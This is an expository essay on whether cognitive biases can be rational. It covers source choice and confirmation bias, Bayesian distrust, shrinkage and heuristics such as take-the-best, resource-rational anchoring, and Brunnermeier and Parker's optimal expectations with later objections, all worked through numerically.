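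The chance of a wrong verdict also falls exponentially. In this example, each report multiplies it by about 0.85. The chance of error falls exponentially with a single fixed source too, but each report from the neutral newspaper multiplies it by about 0.92. Starting from 0.5, the reader needs 21 well-chosen reports to bring the chance of error below 1%, compared with 35 from the neutral newspaper. This saving is useful, but much smaller than Brody and colleagues suggest when they contrast exponential improvement with the slow improvement from a fixed source.

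This reader also takes contrary evidence seriously, unlike someone with confirmation bias in the usual sense. After 20 reports the reader may be 99% sure that prices will rise, but one contrary report from a friendly newspaper would bring that down to 1%. Someone who chose the same newspapers but discounted contrary reports would lose the benefit.

### Do newspapers and witnesses fit the model?

Brody and colleagues assume that different sources have no joint probability distribution, meaning that no single set of probabilities describes what they would report together. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, so Brody and colleagues use the mathematics of quantum theory, though they do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

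Newspapers and witnesses do not seem to meet this assumption. Anyone can buy two newspapers every morning and count how often both predict a rise, and a detective can compare what two witnesses say in separate interviews. The assumption is more plausible for a reader's impressions. If reading one newspaper changes how a person understands the next, the order matters, and there may be no fact about how the person would have interpreted both at once. Brody and colleagues cite evidence that order often matters in this way.

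The figures above do not depend on this assumption, because each report in the calculations depends only on the truth and on the chosen newspaper. Ordinary newspapers with the same error rates would produce the same results if their mistakes were independent. The preference for a friendly source after one report holds even more generally, whenever newspapers that miss fewer rises also give more false alarms. The reason is the same one that makes a response bias optimal in signal detection theory when one possibility is more common.

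The practical requirements are harder to meet. The reader needs newspapers with a wide range of leanings and must know how often each is wrong. Real newspapers often rely on the same news agencies, and witnesses may talk to each other, so their mistakes are not independent. Brody and colleagues also assume that no source is deliberately deceptive, and they warn that someone could exploit a preference for friendly sources to spread false beliefs.

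The usual Bayesian advice to someone still gathering evidence is to choose the most informative source, the one that reduces uncertainty most on average. When sources of every slant are available, this source also minimises the chance of error, but when the choice is limited it may not. In an example from Brody and colleagues, a reader who is 70% confident in a view can choose between only two newspapers. The first favours that view and reduces the chance of error from 30% to 27%. The second leans the opposite way and is nearly twice as informative, but nothing it could report would change the reader's verdict, so the chance of error stays at 30%. The first newspaper is better if the reader must decide now, but the second may be better if the reader will keep reading.

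### Distrust that follows from Bayes' rule

Some people who seem to discount evidence are updating correctly, given that they aren't sure its source is reliable. Suppose a resident is 90% sure that a local bridge is safe and then reads on a website that the bridge is unsafe. The resident thinks there is an 80% chance that the website is careful, in which case its reports are right 90% of the time. If it isn't careful, its reports are no better than coin tosses.

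If the website is careful, the chance of an "unsafe" report is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it is worthless, the chance is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the website is careful falls to

0.8 × 0.18 / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.59

| | Probability that the bridge is safe | Probability that the website is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| After a "safe" report | 0.98 | 0.87 |
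| After an "unsafe" report | 0.66 | 0.59 |

If a resident trusted the website completely, their confidence would have dropped to 0.50 after the "unsafe" report. The more cautious resident's confidence drops less, and they also come to trust the website less. This resident has made no mistake, though an observer might call the response confirmation bias.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, give a general account of this kind of reasoning. They drop the requirement of complete trust from a set of conditions that together imply Bayesian updating. They prove that a person who meets the remaining conditions still uses Bayes' rule, but takes the probability of each report to be

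τ × (its probability if the source works as described) + (1 − τ) × (its probability under some other theory)

where τ is the person's trust in the description. In the bridge example, τ is 0.8 and the other theory is the coin toss.

Under this rule, a rare message can be less convincing than a common one. Noor and Yang give the example of a text from a sibling's number asking for money. If the sibling often texts, the request is probably genuine. If the sibling nearly always phones, the same text may be a scam, even though a genuine text would be equally good evidence of need in both cases. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which people changed their beliefs less, on average, when a signal was rarer but equally diagnostic.

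Distrust does not explain every case of discounting, though. Suppose a neighbour shares the resident's initial opinion of the website but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the bridge is safe. After the "unsafe" report, the neighbour's trust rises to 0.87 while the resident's falls to 0.59. Yet the report multiplies the odds of "safe" by the same factor, 0.22, for both of them. Hahn and Harris argue that people with opposing views need not find the same report equally diagnostic. In a case like this, the report's diagnosticity would differ between them only if they already had different opinions about the source, perhaps because of its earlier reports.

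In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime, and both groups became more convinced of their original views. The bridge example would not produce this result, because one "safe" report and one "unsafe" report would leave the resident and the neighbour with the beliefs they started with. Noor and Yang show that, in their model, mixed evidence can strengthen both sides' views only if they have different theories of how the source might be unreliable. This could happen if each side suspected the source of favouring the other.

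### Filling in ambiguous outcomes

People can also reasonably rely on prior beliefs when they can't tell what they have seen. Rahul Bhui studied this in *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* (2025), using a task that sometimes hid whether an outcome was good or bad but still showed its size. Bhui compares interpreting such outcomes to the way statisticians use what they already know to estimate missing data.

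Suppose a machine has paid out on 8 of 10 turns and the result of the next turn is hidden. With no other information about that result, the best estimate of the probability that it was a win is 0.8. Counting it as 0.8 of a win leaves the estimated payout rate at 0.80, while counting it as a full win raises the rate to 0.82. Only counting it as a full win is a cognitive bias, because that treats a guess as new evidence.

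In Bhui's experiment, a Bayesian model explained people's choices and stated beliefs better than a more traditional learning model. People who were more optimistic also tended to believe that more of the ambiguous outcomes were good. This suggests that people fill in hidden outcomes, but that their general optimism may affect how they do it. The Bayesian model's better fit than one older model does not show that people fill them in correctly. *Ambiguity and confirmatory reward learning*, a later version of the paper, says more cautiously that confirmatory tendencies "might have adaptive facets".

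### Telling real bias from correct distrust

Hahn and Harris set three conditions for counting a bias as harmful to accuracy. People's judgements must be wrong on average, not just occasionally, and the error must appear across a wide range of situations. It must also leave their beliefs less accurate than they would be under some other procedure people could actually use.

In the bridge example, whether the resident looks biased depends on which websites the researcher includes. Suppose the researcher uses only careful websites. The resident's belief will be 0.98 after 82% of the reports and 0.66 after the rest, for an average of 0.92. The resident started at 0.90, so they seem to drift towards what they already believed. But if one website in five really is worthless, as the resident thinks, the average across all websites is exactly 0.90. The resident has a real bias only if worthless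 websites are rarer than that. Researchers who give participants only genuine evidence can therefore mistake reasonable caution for confirmation bias.

A better test would measure how much participants trust the source before they see the evidence, then compare their change in belief with the change Bayes' rule implies at that level of trust. Experimenters can also try to remove doubt by drawing the evidence in front of participants. Some 1960s experiments with coloured chips found that beliefs did not fully return to their starting point after draws that should have cancelled each other out. Hahn and Harris note that participants may have disbelieved the later draws. They also doubt that wishful thinking was the cause, since participants had little reason to care which bag the chips came from.

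The evidence that people avoid contrary information is mixed as well. Hahn and Harris discuss a 2009 review of 67 studies by William Hart and colleagues. On average, participants were almost twice as likely to choose information that agreed with them, but some studies found the opposite. Many of the studies concerned attitudes, which have no correct answer, and the researchers usually told participants in advance which side the information supported. An earlier review found that, on average, people remembered information that agreed with their attitudes no better than information that didn't.

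### When weak evidence does not register

A person can also form a false belief because they ignore weak evidence, whichever side it supports. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, models a person who keeps a mental tally with only a few levels, such as −2 to +2. The person ignores evidence below a threshold strength, and each remaining piece moves the tally one step up or down, however strong it is. They then multiply their starting odds by dˢ, where s is the tally and d is how much they trust it. They can choose d and the threshold, but they have to use the same settings for every question.

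Ignoring weak evidence usually helps a person whose mental tally of the evidence has only a few levels. Weak evidence points the wrong way almost as often as the right way, so counting it moves the tally nearly at random and uses up levels that could record stronger evidence. But the habit misleads people when the evidence for a theory is strong and rare while the evidence against it is weak and common.

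Compte's example is the belief, common among maternity nurses, that more babies arrive at full moon. Suppose 10% of nights are busy, and the theory is that a full moon raises this to 20%. A busy night at full moon is twice as likely if the theory is true, while a quiet one is only 1.125 times as likely if it is false. Other nights are not evidence either way. A nurse who ignores any evidence weaker than 1.5 to 1 will therefore count only the busy full moons, and her tally will climb to +2 and stay there whether or not the theory is true. With d = 2, a nurse who initially gave the theory a 20% chance ends up giving it 50%. Yet if 10 of 100 full moons were busy, the evidence as a whole favours "no effect" by 39 to 1.

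Counting every night equally would not solve the problem. Most nights are quiet even if the moon does have an effect, so the tally would fall to −2 whether or not it does. An accurate tally has to account for how strong each piece of evidence is.

A Bayesian with the same crude tally would not be misled if they knew how it worked, because they would realise that it would reach +2 whether or not the moon had any influence. In this model, ignoring weak evidence is a useful habit for people with limited memory who can't adjust it to each question, but the belief in the moon's influence is a harmful side effect. That belief will grow whatever the nurse thought at the start, even if they were sceptical.

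Compte suggests that considering evidence in batches would reduce the problem. A single quiet full moon is too weak as evidence to register, but 13 in a row favour "no effect" by 4.6 to 1, well above the nurse's threshold.

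## Small samples and limited computation

Although ignoring weak evidence misled the maternity nurse, some psychologists argue that ignoring evidence can make judgements more accurate, especially when people have few observations to learn from. Their argument uses "bias" in its statistical sense, the difference between an estimator's average value and the true value.

### How a biased estimate can have a smaller error

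Suppose the true value of some quantity is μ, and a method produces an estimate T that varies from sample to sample around an average of m. The error in any one estimate has two parts:

T − μ = (T − m) + (m − μ)

Squaring both sides and averaging over samples gives

E[(T − μ)²] = E[(T − m)²] + (m − μ)²

The squaring also produces a cross term, 2(m − μ)(T − m), which averages to zero because T − m does. The left-hand side is the mean squared error. The right-hand side is the variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next, plus the square of the bias. Accepting more bias therefore reduces the mean squared error if the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

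Suppose the true mean is 1 and the sample mean has a variance of 1. The sample mean is unbiased, so its expected squared error is also 1. Halving the sample mean cuts the variance to 0.25 but adds a squared bias of 0.25, because the halved estimate averages 0.5. Its expected squared error is therefore 0.5. But if the true mean is 3, the halved estimate averages 1.5, so its squared bias is 2.25 and its expected squared error is 2.5, compared with 1 for the sample mean. Halving reduces the error only when the true mean is within about 1.73 of zero.

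Shrinking estimates can reduce error even when a statistician doesn't know roughly where the truth is. Charles Stein showed this in 1956, and in 1961 he and Willard James published a formula for doing it. Suppose someone has one observation of each of k unrelated quantities, where k is at least 3, and each observation has an independent, bell-shaped error with a variance of 1. The James-Stein estimator multiplies every observation by 1 − (k − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared observations. Whatever the true values are, its total squared error, averaged over samples, is smaller than that of the raw observations. With ten quantities, this average is 10 for the raw observations, but for the James-Stein estimates it is about 6.2 if every true value is 1 and about 9.3 if every true value is 3. The gain never disappears, but it shrinks as the true values move further from zero, because large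 observations make S large and the formula then changes them very little. The guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate of one unusual quantity can get worse.

### Simple rules that predict well

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) applies this reasoning to the mind. Psychologists usually say that people give up some accuracy to save effort when they use mental shortcuts. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that shortcuts are often more accurate than methods that use more information, and would be worth using even if gathering and processing information took no effort. They call this a less-is-more effect.

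Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two options ranks higher on some measure. A person using it checks yes-or-no cues one at a time, starting with the most valid, until one differs between the two options, then follows that cue and ignores the rest. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs it can tell apart.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the rule with homelessness in American cities. The most valid cue is rent control, with a validity of 0.90. Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago does not, so the rule correctly picks Los Angeles as the city with the higher rate of homelessness. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so the rule uses the next cue, a low vacancy rate, which correctly favours Chicago. The rule picks New York over Chicago because only New York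 has rent control, but Chicago has more homeless people per million residents.

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 real data sets, including house prices, professors' salaries and ozone levels. They compared it with other methods, including multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives the cues the weights that best fit the data, and tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them equal weight. They trained each method on half of the data and tested its predictions on the other half.

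| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct predictions on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 68% |

Regression fitted the data it had learned from better than either simple rule did, but predicted new data worse. The differences are small, but Gigerenzer and Brighton report that experienced decision theorists at early talks about the result had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

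Later tests compared take-the-best with stronger methods. Nick Chater and colleagues tested it against a neural network and other flexible methods on the task of judging which of two cities is larger. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, and did worse when they learned from more. But their test included the cities the methods had learned from, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton tested a similar set of methods only on new cities, take-the-best did better than the others at every sample size.

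Results were more mixed for financial data. A study of seven investment problems compared the simple rule of dividing money equally among the available funds with 14 sophisticated models, each with ten years of stock prices to learn from. The equal split ranked first on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another.

### Why they work, and when they fail

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with the distinction between bias and variance. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so it also fits chance features of the sample, and its predictions change from one sample to another. They simulated 30 noisy temperature readings from a cubic curve. A fitted cubic predicted new temperatures best. A quadratic is biased because it cannot take the cubic's shape, but it still predicted better than a polynomial of degree 10, which can take that shape but varied much more between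 samples.

Take-the-best has low variance because it ignores how the cues overlap. Accounting for overlap requires estimating how useful each cue is in the cases that earlier cues leave undecided, and a small sample contains few such cases. When Gigerenzer and Brighton changed take-the-best to order its cues this way, its accuracy on the city task fell to about that of the complex methods.

The same change can also improve predictions. The careful version predicted better than take-the-best in an artificial environment where the cues were uncorrelated and each mattered more than all the less valid ones together. Take-the-best had no statistical bias there, but its variance was higher. In another artificial environment take-the-best won, again with no bias. These two comparisons therefore support a narrower conclusion than the article's subtitle, *Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences*,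 because low variance improved the predictions and in these cases did not require any bias.

Methods that use more information have the advantage when data are plentiful. In one set of house prices, take-the-best beat regression after learning from 20 comparisons but lost after learning from 100. These methods can also do better when a lot of computation is available. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that a Bayesian network, which estimates the important connections between cues, needed days of computing time but predicted better than take-the-best across the 20 datasets, by up to three percentage points on average.

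People seem to notice which rule suits their situation. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, participants played bank consultants who judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Take-the-best gave the right answer about 90% of the time for one group, while a rule that weighed all the cues was equally accurate for another. As participants received feedback, choices that fitted take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second.

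### A Bayesian shrinks estimates too

The main objection is that ordinary regression is a poor model of an unbiased reasoner. Regression uses only the data, whereas a Bayesian's prior already pulls estimates towards the prior's average, as it did for the newcomer who estimated how often it rains.

Suppose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of A, and a person sees one observation with an error variance of 1. The mean of the person's posterior is the observation multiplied by A/(A + 1). If A is 1, a person who follows Bayes' rule halves the observation, as in the earlier example. The table shows the mean squared error for three values of A.

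| Variance of the true values (A) | Ignore the observation and guess 0 | Take the observation at face value | Use Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

When A is 0.25, a person who ignores the observation does much better than one who takes it at face value, which is a less-is-more effect. But the Bayesian, who multiplies the observation by 0.2, does better than both. The Bayesian's estimate is statistically biased, but again this is not a cognitive bias. Even the James-Stein estimator fits this pattern. It uses the observations themselves to estimate the right amount of shrinkage, since a wide scatter suggests that A is large.

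Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, make the objection precise by showing that tallying and take-the-best are themselves extreme forms of Bayesian inference. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights w that minimise

(squared error on the data) + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The second term penalises large weights. It has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for each weight, and a larger λ corresponds to a narrower, stronger prior. Parpart and colleagues then assume that the person knows which way each cue points, so the prior rules out weights with the wrong sign.

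As this prior gets stronger, the data have less influence, and every weight shrinks towards zero. The weights also become proportionally more equal, because each depends almost entirely on a prior that is the same for all cues. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which option wins a comparison. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, all cues count equally, and the method becomes tallying.

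A different prior leads to take-the-best. It keeps the information about each cue's own validity but suppresses the information about how cues overlap. When the prior has zero strength, the method is ordinary regression. At infinite strength, the method weights each cue in isolation, and a person who then follows whichever cue gives the strongest signal makes the same choices as take-the-best. This derivation is less purely Bayesian than the one for tallying, because following a single cue comes from an added decision rule and not from the prior.

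Parpart and colleagues tested the full range of priors on the same 20 datasets. With 10 or 20 comparisons to learn from, take-the-best beat ordinary regression on 18 datasets, and a version of tallying that had to learn each cue's direction beat it on 11. But priors of medium strength usually did better than either extreme. When the methods were given every cue's direction, regression outperformed tallying, and medium priors did best on all 20 datasets. Some of tallying's earlier success therefore came from regression getting the direction of a cue wrong.

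Medium priors did best partly because Parpart and colleagues tried 21 strengths in the test with known directions, so the best one was likely to fall somewhere between the two ends. A person would also have to find the right strength, whereas tallying has nothing to adjust. Finding it may not be very hard, because the best strength was roughly the same whether the methods learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons.

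The strong version of "less is more", that throwing information away can beat every way of using it, is therefore false for anyone who has the right prior and can compute freely. It is still true that ignoring information can beat a method that gives it too much weight, and a person who doesn't know the right prior may have no better method available. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses simple rules because the full calculation is too hard, or does something closer to the full calculation that only looks like a simple rule in experiments.

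Gigerenzer's results also led Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, to suggest building human-like cognitive biases into learning systems that have little data or face changing conditions. They called this a tentative first step and gave no technical designs. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, model how people discover different heuristics, which is related to the proposal but does not test it. The objection from priors also applies here, since a learning system could have a suitable prior without copying a human error.

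### Stopping an estimate early

The case for shortcuts is stronger when computation is limited. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) take their standard from artificial intelligence research, where a program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better on the same hardware. They apply this standard to people by asking which way of thinking makes the best use of limited time and processing power.

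The most detailed test of their approach concerns anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay too close to a starting number. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. Participants then estimated the percentage, giving higher estimates when the wheel had landed on a high number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, or "anchor", and adjust it too little.

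*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) sets out a model in which adjusting too little from an anchor is the best policy. It develops an idea from *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012). In the model, a person has knowledge that makes some answers more probable than others but cannot work out the best answer directly, so they start at the anchor and repeatedly consider a small random change. If the new number is more probable, they accept it. If it is less probable, they accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new number's probability to the old one's. This is a standard computer method for drawing samples from a complicated distribution. After enough steps, the anchor no longer affects the answer.

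Each step takes time. Let x be the true value, x̂ₜ the estimate after t steps, and γ the cost of a step, measured in the same units as the error. The best number of steps is the t that minimises

E[ |x̂ₜ − x| ] + γ × t

The pull of the anchor shrinks by a roughly constant proportion with each step. If the anchor is a and the proportion left after each step is r, the average estimate is approximately

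a × rᵗ + x × (1 − rᵗ)

Suppose the anchor is 65, the true percentage is 25, and r is 0.8. If a step is as bad as one more percentage point of error, γ is 1. The table counts only the error due to the anchor and leaves out random variation.

| Steps | Error left from the anchor | Cost of the steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 5 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 10 | 14.3 |
| 15 | 1.4 | 15 | 16.4 |
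| 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 |

Stopping after ten steps is best and gives an average estimate of 29.3. The eleventh step would reduce the error by only 0.9, which is less than the penalty for taking it. If the penalty were 2 per step, stopping after seven would be best and would give an average estimate of 33.4.

People can't know how far the truth is from the anchor, so Lieder assumes that they choose a number of steps that works well on average for that kind of question. With the number of steps fixed, doubling the anchor's distance from the truth doubles the remaining bias. In experiments, anchoring does increase with distance at first, but it levels off when anchors become absurd.

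Good suggested in 1983 that people should weigh the benefit of further thought against the time and effort it takes. This advice could lead to a regress, because working out how long to think also takes thought. Bounded optimality avoids the regress by comparing whole programs, including the part that determines when to stop.

In this model, the benefit comes from stopping early, and the bias is a side effect. The person would be better off with the same ten steps and no pull from the anchor. They could remove the bias on average by reversing the formula. About 10.7% of the anchor remains in the estimate after ten steps, so they would subtract 10.7% of 65 from 29.3 and divide the result by 0.893, which gives 25. This correction would magnify the random variation in the estimate, and the person would need to know r, much as a person with a noisy memory has to know how noisy it is. So anchoring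 is optimal only among ways of thinking that do not include the correction.

### Could the right costs justify anything?

The model matches several published experiments. In one, participants answered 15 questions after seeing either a low or a high anchor, and the gap between the two groups' estimates was on average 48% of the gap between the anchors. The model gave 53%. It also predicted fairly well which questions would show the most anchoring (correlation 0.62).

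But Lieder estimated the effort each step takes, and its typical size, from the same results that the model was meant to explain. Critics could object that a theorist can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing how much effort thinking takes after seeing the results. The theorist could explain a small adjustment by assuming that thinking takes a lot of effort, and a large one by assuming that it takes little.

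An experiment on distraction shows how much freedom a modeller has in choosing the penalty for each step of thinking. Participants adjusted their estimates less when they had to keep a string of eight letters in mind. To reproduce this, the model needed a penalty per step of 4.58% of the penalty for an error for distracted participants, and 0.003% for the others. Distraction plausibly makes thinking harder, but it is much less plausible that remembering eight letters raises the penalty more than a thousandfold, and the experiment did not measure that penalty separately.

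A better test sets the penalties for time and error in advance. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys did this in two experiments that varied the two penalties independently and controlled what participants knew. Participants adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for error was higher, whether they had been given the anchor or had come up with it themselves. These results rule out the view that anchoring is a fixed reflex. They are weaker evidence that people stop adjusting at the best point, because anyone who tries harder when accuracy matters more would also adjust more.

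Theorists can broaden what counts as a benefit as well as what counts as a cost. In *Belief as a non-epistemic adaptive benefit*, Gelpi, Cunningham and Buchsbaum (2020) propose that resource-rational models should count the sense of belonging people get from sharing their group's beliefs. They conclude that it can be rational to dismiss evidence that threatens a person's place in the group, and that even belief polarisation, the pattern in the death-penalty experiment, may be a rational use of limited resources. People may well value belonging that much, but unless researchers measure its value separately, a model that includes it can explain both dismissing the evidence and accepting it.

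Resource-rational models would be easier to refute if researchers measured how much a person values resources such as time in one task and used the same figures to predict that person's bias in another. For anchoring, they could offer participants money to wait before answering, work out how much each person values a second, and then predict how far each will adjust from the anchor.

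## Optimism valued for how it feels

People can benefit from a belief without acting on it, through a sense of belonging or the pleasure of looking forward to something. A person who expects good news can enjoy the expectation for weeks, whatever the news turns out to be. Economists call this pleasure, and the distress of expecting something bad, anticipatory utility. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) use it in *Optimal Expectations* to argue that a somewhat optimistic belief can be better for a person than a correct one.

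Their argument allows a belief to affect a person's welfare directly, not only through the act it leads to. The people in their model start with an overly optimistic prior, which is their only error. They update it by Bayes' rule and always choose the act that looks best to them, so the argument does not rely on noise, weak will or limited computing power.

### Why a little optimism costs so little

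In the model, a person's happiness at any moment depends on what they are enjoying now, what they remember enjoying and what they expect to enjoy later. Well-being is the average of this happiness over a lifetime of T periods:

W = E[ (1/T) × Σ over t of Êₜ(U) ]

U is lifetime utility, Êₜ(U) is how much of it the person expects at time t, and E is an average that uses the true probabilities. The person's beliefs determine how they feel and what they do, but the true probabilities determine what happens to them. Brunnermeier and Parker call beliefs optimal if they maximize W. Such beliefs can exaggerate a person's chance of winning a lottery, but only if the person has a ticket.

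Suppose a person will receive a prize of 1 if some event happens, and the true chance of the event is 0.5. The person can also bet on the event. A bet of size x wins x if the event happens, loses x if it does not, and costs a fee of x²/2 either way. Anticipation has a weight of 0.2, so expecting a total payoff of 1 is worth 0.2 to them while they wait.

Someone who thinks the chance is q expects the bet to bring in (2q − 1)x − x²/2, and this is largest when x = 2q − 1. A person with the correct belief therefore does not bet. If b is the bias, q − 0.5, an optimist bets 2b. Wins and losses cancel out on average, so the optimist loses the fee, which is 2b². But the optimist also expects a total payoff of 0.5 + b + 2b² instead of 0.5, so the net gain is

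0.2 × (b + 2b²) − 2b² = 0.2b − 1.6b²

This is largest when b is 0.0625, which makes the best belief 0.5625.

| Belief (q) | Size of bet | Gain in anticipation | Average loss from the bet | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.00204 | 0.00020 | 0.00184 |
| 0.5625 | 0.125 | 0.01406 | 0.00781 | 0.00625 |
| 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05600 | 0.08000 | −0.02400 |

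When the bias is small, doubling it roughly doubles the gain in anticipation but quadruples the loss. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order. The loss grows this way because the correct bet is at the peak of a smooth payoff curve, where the curve is almost flat. (If it still sloped there, a slightly different bet would be better.) A slightly wrong bet is therefore almost as good as the right one, while every extra point of belief adds to the pleasure of waiting.

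The person must already have a stake in the event. Without one, the first-order gain disappears, because the person has little to look forward to.

### What happens when more is at stake

If the winnings, losses and fee of the bet are all k times larger, the best bias is 0.0625/k. With k = 10, the best belief is 0.50625 and the net gain is only 0.000625. If k is one eighth or less, the best belief is certainty that the event will happen. The model therefore predicts that biases are large when mistakes do little harm and shrink almost to nothing as the harm grows. Brunnermeier and Parker note that professional weather forecasters and oddsmakers make very accurate predictions.

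The size of the bias also depends on how much anticipation matters. Brunnermeier and Parker's model of investment gives anticipation and outcomes equal weight. With equal weights in the betting example, the best belief is certainty of winning, whatever the size of the bet, because the pleasure of expecting to win exactly offsets the loss the bet causes. In the investment model, beliefs stay less extreme because investors would do almost anything to avoid losing everything. The claim that some optimism helps is therefore much more secure than any claim about how much optimism is best.

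In that model, optimistic investors either put more into a risky asset than unbiased investors would, or bet against it when unbiased investors would buy it. They may also buy lottery-like assets that lose money on average. In one numerical example, an asset does well 75% of the time. About 78% of investors overestimate that chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% underestimate it at 38% and bet against it. Both groups have the same well-being.

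### Whether anticipation counts as welfare

On average, the optimist who believes 0.5625 ends up with 0.0078 less than an unbiased neighbour but enjoys the wait more. That is a good exchange only if the enjoyment counts. Brunnermeier and Parker argue that it would be odd for people to care enough about the future to plan for it but feel nothing when they think about it. They accept that correct beliefs would be best if only outcomes counted.

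The premise is plausible for a person's own happiness, since most people spend much of their lives worrying or hoping. It does not show that comfort is a good reason to believe something, or that natural selection would favour the bias. A pleasant feeling helps a gene spread only if it also affects survival or reproduction. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that happiness might do this, and cite studies that link it to better health.

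### Whether beliefs can be set this way

People cannot choose to believe that the chance is 0.5625. Brunnermeier and Parker describe the process that produces this belief as "hard-wired and subconscious", and it works only if the person is unaware of it. Someone who knew how it worked could calculate that the true chance was 0.5, and would lose the extra pleasure.

The process also has to respond to the true probability and to the harm a mistake would do. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people start with a hopeful first impression and think harder about it when more is at stake. The brain would then not need to store a correct estimate and hide it. This account predicts that people become less biased when they have more to lose from being wrong.

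*Optimistic versus Pessimistic* (Chen 2013) describes an experiment by Guy Mayraz that tested this prediction. Participants studied a chart of an asset's past prices and predicted a later price. They earned a bonus for accuracy and a separate payment that rose with the price for some participants and fell with it for others. Those who would gain from a high price predicted higher prices than the others, which looks like wishful thinking. But the bias was no smaller when the accuracy bonus was larger, whereas in the betting example, doubling the stakes halves the best bias. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people believe what they would like to be true, rather than adjusting the bias to its consequences.

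### Spiegler's objections

Chen also sets out two objections from Spiegler (2008), in *On two points of view regarding revealed preference and behavioral economics*. One concerns how economists infer preferences from choices. This normally requires that a person who picks A over B will not switch to B when offered a third option they do not want. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, adding such an option can make the person switch.

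Suppose a coin toss decides the value of three tickets, and anticipation counts as much as the average payoff.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| C | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |

If only A and B are on offer, the best plan is to be certain of heads and take A. The person looks forward to 4 and gets 2 on average, for a total of 6. Being certain of tails and taking B gives 5.7. Once C is on offer, a person who is certain of heads will take C, for a total of 5.5. To keep choosing A, they would have to lower the probability they give heads to 0.8, for a total of 5.2. The best plan is now to be certain of tails and take B. Adding C changes the person's choice from A to B, even though they never take C. An unbiased person chooses A with or without C.

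This makes it hard for an observer to infer such a person's preferences from their choices. The model may still be right, because real choices may also depend on rejected options. Brunnermeier and Parker list such an effect among the behaviour their theory can explain.

The other objection is that people in Brunnermeier and Parker's model never avoid information, as Spiegler proved. People who want pleasant beliefs should sometimes avoid bad news, and real people do. Golman and Loewenstein cite several studies in which people turned down medical tests, and note that this happens even when taking the test would only mean ticking a box while giving a blood sample. People in the model are ordinary Bayesians once their optimistic prior is in place. They expect good and bad news to balance out, so they don't expect a test to make them feel worse on average, and it may help them choose.

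This is the more damaging objection, because refusing to look at evidence is one of the most obvious ways to protect a pleasant belief. Eliaz and Spiegler (2005) found that models in which people care directly about their beliefs but update them correctly also explain unusual attitudes to information poorly. Chen gives their example of a patient who wants to know everything when she is fairly sure that she is healthy, but not when she is less sure.

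### When disappointment reverses the result

Brunnermeier and Parker count the pleasure of expecting a prize but not the disappointment of failing to get it. Chen's model adds this disappointment. People in the model compare what they get with what they expected, and falling short hurts them more than exceeding their expectations by the same amount pleases them.

In the example of the prize of 1, without the bet, optimism makes the person worse off if each unit of disappointment is a loss of 0.4 and each unit of pleasant surprise is a gain of 0.1. Raising their estimate of the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.02 in anticipation. Half the time they win and are less pleasantly surprised, which takes away 0.005 on average. The other half of the time they lose and are more disappointed, which takes away 0.02 on average. The net effect is a loss of 0.005, so they would do better to underestimate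 their chance of winning.

Disappointment grows in direct proportion to the bias, so unlike the loss from a bad bet, it still matters when the bias is small. With these figures, optimism helps only if the true chance of winning is above two thirds, which makes disappointment rare enough. Chen's model has a similar cut-off, which depends on how much people dislike losses and how heavily they discount the future. If they do not discount it at all, pessimism is always better.

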